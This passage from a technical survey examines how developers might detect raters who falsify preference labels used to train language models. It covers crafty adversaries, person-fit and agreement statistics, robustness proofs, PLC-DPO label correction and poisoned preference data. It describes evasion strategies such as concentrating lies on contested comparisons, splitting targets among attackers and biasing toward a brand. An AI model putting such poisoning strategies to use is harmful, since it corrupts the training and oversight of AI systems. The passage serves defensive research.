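A rater model can include this kind of attacker explicitly. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty* (Kurve, Miller and Kesidis, 2013) separates a rater's skill from their intention. It defines a simple adversary, who gives wrong answers whenever they know the right one, and a "crafty" adversary, who does so only on harder items.

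Let s = σ(a × (skill − difficulty)) be the chance that a rater can solve an item, where a sets how sharply that chance changes. A rater who can't solve it guesses. The crafty adversary also has a threshold below their skill, and t = σ(b × (threshold − difficulty)) is the chance that they treat an item as easy enough to answer honestly. With two labels, the chances of a correct answer are

- honest rater: (1 + s)/2
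- simple adversary: (1 − s)/2
- crafty adversary: (1 − s)/2 + s × t

The table uses a = b = 2. The first three raters have a skill of 2, and the crafty adversary has a threshold of 0.

| Chance of a correct answer | Difficulty −2 | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, skill 2 | nearly 100% | 94% | 75% | 51% |
| Simple adversary | nearly 0% | 6% | 25% | 49% |
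| Crafty adversary | 98% | 16% | 26% | 49% |
| Honest, skill 0 | 99% | 56% | 51% | 50% |

An honest rater's accuracy falls steadily towards 50% as items get harder. The crafty adversary's accuracy drops far below 50%, then rises again on items that they can't solve either. This dip distinguishes the adversary from an honest rater with little skill.

Kurve and colleagues tested only the simple adversary, so their experiments don't show whether a model can detect the dip in real votes. A model without the crafty type would probably treat this attacker as honest but unskilled, provided it inferred the right answers. That mistake would still help the developer, because at difficulty 1 the attacker's vote would have a weight of about 0.2, compared with 2.8 for a skilled honest rater. A model that correctly classified the attacker as crafty could reverse the vote, giving it a weight of −1.6.

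Another approach drops the formula that links accuracy to difficulty. *Generative Models for Learning from Crowds* (Hong, 2017) assigns each item to one of several difficulty levels and gives every rater a separate table of error rates for each level. With two levels, the model could represent an attacker who is 98% accurate on easy items and 10% accurate on hard ones. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on three real datasets and one synthetic one.

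This flexibility brings back the label-flip symmetry. Because the error rates on hard items are independent of those on easy ones, the model could flip the labels on the hard items alone and fit the votes equally well. A good record on clear items no longer protects an attacker, but it doesn't identify the honest raters either.

When attackers concentrate on hard comparisons, fitting the model from the majority vote may lead to the wrong solution. Suppose six honest raters and two attackers judge each hard comparison, and honest raters are right 60% of the time. The honest votes favour the right answer by 1.2 on average, but the attackers add two votes for the wrong one. The fitted model could then treat the attackers as near-perfect and the honest raters as worse than chance. At this level of difficulty, the attackers outweigh the honest raters' average margin once they cast more than a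 fifth as many votes as the honest raters do. Gold questions at the hard level would distinguish this solution from the correct one.

Hong also describes a variant in which all raters share the same fixed error rates at the easiest and hardest levels. Votes on the hardest items then can't count against a particular rater, which protects an attacker completely on those items. But a good reputation also gives the attacker no extra weight on them.

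### Person-fit statistics

Examiners have a related problem when a pupil copies answers or skips part of a test. They use person-fit statistics, which measure how well one person's pattern of answers matches a fitted test model.

A simple version counts Guttman errors, which are pairs of questions where someone gets the easier one wrong and the harder one right. Another takes the log-likelihood of the person's answers at their estimated ability, subtracts the value the model predicts, and divides by the standard deviation. A strongly negative score indicates an unlikely pattern of answers. The table shows both measures under the Rasch model for the three raters from the earlier example, which had 90 clear and 10 contested comparisons.

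| | Careful honest rater | Careless honest rater | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on clear comparisons | 90 | 88 | 90 |
| Right on contested comparisons | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Guttman errors | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Standardised log-likelihood | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 |

The attacker has the best fit of the three, because a test model predicts that someone of moderate ability will get easy items right and hard ones wrong. Under GLAD, all three standardised scores are within 0.1 of zero, so the statistic provides no warning there either. A developer could also investigate unusually high scores, but honest raters who make no mistakes on clear comparisons tend to get positive scores too.

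Testing the contested comparisons separately is more informative. The attacker's Rasch ability implies a 35% chance of being right on each one, so the probability of ten errors is 1.3%. GLAD's leniency keeps the attacker's estimated ability higher, implying a 57% chance of being right on each, which lowers the probability of ten errors to 0.02%. But this is the below-chance test again, and it requires knowing the right answers.

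### Agreement between raters

A developer can look for coordinated lies without knowing which response is better. Two honest raters who each have a 60% chance of choosing the left-hand response agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, whereas two attackers with the same plan always agree.

| Agreement between | Attackers know the right answer and vote against it | Attackers favour a brand in near ties |
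|---|---|---|
| Two honest raters | 52% | 50% |
| An honest rater and an attacker | 40% | 50% |
| Two attackers | 100% | 100% |

The first column assumes that honest raters are right 60% of the time. The second assumes that they choose at random.

If two honest raters have a 52% chance of agreeing on each contested comparison, they agree on ten in a row with probability 0.0014. A thousand raters form almost 500,000 pairs, so about 720 honest pairs would agree on all ten. Requiring twenty agreements in a row would leave about one false alarm, and requiring thirty would make one very unlikely.

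Few raters share that many comparisons. In a dataset the size of MultiPref, two people who each judge 180 randomly chosen comparisons share about three. A developer could assign the same contested comparisons to pairs of raters it suspects, but attackers could respond by dividing up the targets so that no two of them vote on the same one. They could then no longer outvote honest raters together, although a lone attacker can still change the result of a contested comparison that has only four votes.

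The 12-point gap between the first two rows can expose even a lone attacker who knows the right answers. Suppose the attacker judges 70 contested comparisons and three honest raters also judge each one. The attacker's average agreement with those three is about 3.4 standard errors below an honest rater's. If the attacker is only as good as other raters at finding the better response and reverses each judgement, the gap shrinks to four points, or 1.1 standard errors. There is no gap if the attacker instead favours a brand in near ties.

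Honest raters can agree perfectly because they share tastes, so perfect agreement doesn't prove collusion. If 60% of raters always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones, the average agreement between two raters is 52% when the answers differ only in length, but raters with the same taste agree every time. The developer would find two large blocs and would need other evidence to decide whether anyone was lying.

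*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) proposes a method for finding adversaries whose answers may depend on one another. The method assumes that adversaries see the items but not the honest raters' answers, and that honest raters do better than chance. In principle, it can work even when all but K² of the raters are adversaries, where K is the number of labels. With two labels, four honest raters could be enough, although the practical limit depends on what other information the developer has. The assumption that honest raters do better than chance fails on near ties.

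### Guarantees against arbitrary attackers

Some studies prove results about attackers who can use any strategy, including a concentrated attack. Each proof relies on assumptions about the honest raters that tend to fail on contested comparisons.

In *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) assume that most raters are honest, and they look for raters whose votes are outliers. For subjective items, they define the true label as the majority opinion of the population. Their method ignores unanimous items, so an attacker gets no credit for agreeing with everyone on clear comparisons.

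The soft-penalty algorithm gives each rater on a divided item a penalty of one over the number of people who voted the same way, then averages each rater's penalties. On a 6–4 split, each majority voter receives 1/6 and each minority voter 1/4. On a 9–1 split, the lone dissenter receives a penalty of 1.

This rule discounts errors on contested comparisons, much as GLAD does. Suppose an attacker votes with the minority on ten comparisons that split 6–4. The attacker's average penalty is 0.25, while an honest rater who votes with the majority 60% of the time averages 0.20. If the honest rater also makes mistakes on two clear comparisons and is the only dissenter on each, that average rises to 0.33, and the algorithm would rank the honest rater below the attacker.

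Jagabathula and colleagues show that a large coalition can defeat the soft penalty completely. Suppose every item has r honest raters, who are always right, and k attackers, who are always wrong, with k larger than r. Each honest rater has a penalty of 1/r and each attacker only 1/k, so removing the k raters with the highest penalties removes honest raters first. Majority voting gets every item wrong in this case, and so does EM if it starts from the majority vote.

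No method can fully solve the problem, even if every honest rater is perfect. If there is one honest rater and one attacker who always gives the opposite answer, no one can tell from the votes which is which. Jagabathula and colleagues extend this to k attackers who collude and know the honest votes. For some assignments of items to raters, these attackers are indistinguishable from k honest raters, so a method that uses only the votes can do no better than guess.

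For any assignment of items to raters, there is a proven lower bound on the number of items that k attackers can affect. It depends on the largest set of items labelled by no more than k honest raters in total. For at least half of that set, the attackers can make it impossible to infer the labels better than by guessing. With exactly four honest raters per item, 100 attackers could affect at least about a dozen items. That is very few in a dataset of 10,000, but the proof assumes that honest raters never make mistakes.

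A second algorithm limits the damage by assigning penalties differently. On each divided item, it gives one representative from each side a full penalty of 1, choosing representatives so that the penalties are spread as evenly as possible over all raters. It then accepts the answer whose representative has the lower total. A rater involved in many conflicts tends to build up a high total, which makes a widespread attack harder to hide.

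Suppose 200 perfect honest raters cover 10,000 comparisons so evenly that each rater could represent 50 comparisons. Under the guarantee, ten attackers could then affect at least 225 comparisons and at most 1,000, whatever their strategy. The upper limit grows with the share of honest raters who make mistakes. On contested comparisons, nearly every honest rater sometimes makes a mistake, so the limit rises to the whole dataset.

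On five real datasets, removing up to ten raters flagged by the algorithms still improved the accuracy of six aggregation methods by 9.8% on average. Some raters' votes evidently lowered accuracy, but the result doesn't show that any of these raters lied selectively.

*Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) allows almost half the raters to behave arbitrarily. At least n/2 + 2 of the n raters (52 out of 100) must each have an error rate below one half that is the same for every item. The rest can have any error rate on any item and can coordinate perfectly, but each rater's vote may depend only on the item, not on other raters' votes.

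Their method starts from how often each pair of raters agrees. For raters with average error rates e₁ and e₂, the probability of agreement is

1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁e₂ + 2 × covariance

The covariance is positive when two raters tend to err on the same items. It is zero if either rater has the same error rate on every item. The algorithm searches for error rates and covariances that explain all the agreement rates and fit the assumed majority. Kleindessner and Awasthi prove that the exact equations have at most one such solution. They also construct a case in which only half the raters behave regularly and the equations have two solutions, with the good and bad raters swapped.

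Differences in item difficulty violate the method's central assumption even when every rater is honest. If raters are right on 95% of clear comparisons and 60% of contested ones, and a fifth of the comparisons are contested, their average error rate is 12%. Two of them would agree 78.9% of the time if errors were equally likely on every item, but they agree 82.8% of the time because their errors are concentrated on the same hard comparisons. The method could misclassify this shared difficulty as coordination.

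A developer could apply the method only to contested comparisons, where honest error rates vary less, but the method requires precise agreement rates. If the agreement rates are accurate to within β, the estimated error rates are guaranteed to be accurate to within an amount proportional to β^(1/4). Because β is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of shared items, halving that amount requires 256 times as many shared items.

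*Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) uses similar information. If every rater has a fixed accuracy p, two raters' agreement rate minus their disagreement rate is (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1). A table of these products has rank one, and attackers appear as corrupted entries. The algorithm filters out extreme values while it reconstructs the table. Clear and contested comparisons would each produce their own rank-one table, but the sum of the two generally does not have rank one, so honest raters could again look corrupted.

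### Correcting labels without identifying the attacker

A developer who can't identify the attacker may still be able to limit the effect of the false labels. PLC-DPO, the training method by Cho and colleagues with a separate state for ties, gives each recorded label three weights that reflect whether it seems clean, flipped or a tie. Training then reinforces a clean label, reverses a flipped one, and discourages a strong preference in a tie.

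The weights come from the model's margin, which measures how much training has shifted it towards the labelled winner and away from the loser. The method subtracts the running average margin and divides by the standard deviation to get a score z. A z well above zero supports the label, one well below zero contradicts it, and one near zero gives little evidence either way. When no state has a clear lead, a gate reduces the correction and ordinary DPO on the recorded label takes its place.

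The table shows the result for equal starting weights and the simplest settings. The last column gives the strength of the correction relative to its maximum.

| Score z | Clean | Flipped | Tie | Strength of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 2% | 2% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 21% | 21% | 36% |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| −0.5 | 21% | 58% | 21% | 36% |
| −2 | 2% | 96% | 2% | 95% |

Cho and colleagues compared the method with others in 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. On average, answers from models trained with it beat those from models trained with ordinary DPO 60.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. In one test with randomly flipped labels, it did best at every flip rate from 5% to 30%. Most of the benefit seems to come from reversing labels. In tests on a small model, removing the flipped state lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to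 51.6%, while removing the tie state lowered it only to 57.6%.

The method is much less reliable at detecting individual false labels. With 20% of labels flipped, a flipped label received a higher flip weight than an unflipped one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the weights of flipped and unflipped labels followed normal curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unflipped labels would catch about 22% of flipped ones. Only about half of the flagged labels would be false.

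The flip weights are also high when few labels are false. The average flip weight was 26.5% when 5% of labels were deliberately flipped and 47.0% when 30% were. Some of the original labels may have been wrong, but a label can also get a negative z when the model agrees with it, if its margin is below the running average. Cho and colleagues warn against using the weights to decide whether an individual label is false.

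This method might correct a concentrated attack if the attacker lies about a bug that the model has learned to recognise from other comparisons. The false label would then contradict the model's margin and receive a high flip weight. If the model can't detect the bug, z will probably be close to zero and training will follow the false label.

Isolated lies about near ties would also tend to go uncorrected, though they do little harm. The tie state's weight barely changes with human disagreement. On MultiPref, it averaged 8.1% for unanimous comparisons, 9.0% for divided ones, and 10.0% where most raters had called a tie.

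Consistent votes for a brand are more dangerous. The method begins with ordinary DPO, during which the model can learn the brand bonus from the attacker's labels. Later labels that favour the brand then look clean, and honest labels that go against it look more like flips. The correction could therefore strengthen the bias. Cho and colleagues recognise that early errors can reinforce themselves, and they use a fixed reference model, a warm-up period and the gate to reduce the risk. They tested the method with flipped labels, but not with a coordinated bias like this.

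Other ways of checking one pair at a time have also performed poorly. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) examines poisoned preference data for image generators. The attack altered images almost invisibly so that a reward model would associate them with a chosen concept. When false alarms were allowed on 1% of clean pairs, each of six detectors caught less than 7% of the poisoned pairs. When they were allowed on 5%, none caught more than 23.8%.

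If 200 of 10,000 pairs were poisoned, the best detector would find about 13 of them at the stricter setting and wrongly flag 98 clean pairs. At the looser setting, it would find about 48 and wrongly flag 490.

The comparison with a concentrated attack is loose because the labels on those images were honest. When new people judged the poisoned pairs, they chose the image the attacker wanted 92% of the time. New raters would be more useful against false votes on contested text, since their honest votes would again favour the response most people prefer.

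A detector that judges each pair separately also ignores who supplied the label. Suppose false labels score 0.87 standard deviations higher than honest ones on average, which matches the 73% figure under the same normal curves. If the scores were independent, the average over 70 false labels from one attacker would be about seven standard errors above the honest average. Even a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would come to 1.7 standard errors. A developer could therefore combine weak evidence by adding up each rater's flip weights, although honest raters with unusual tastes would also get high totals.
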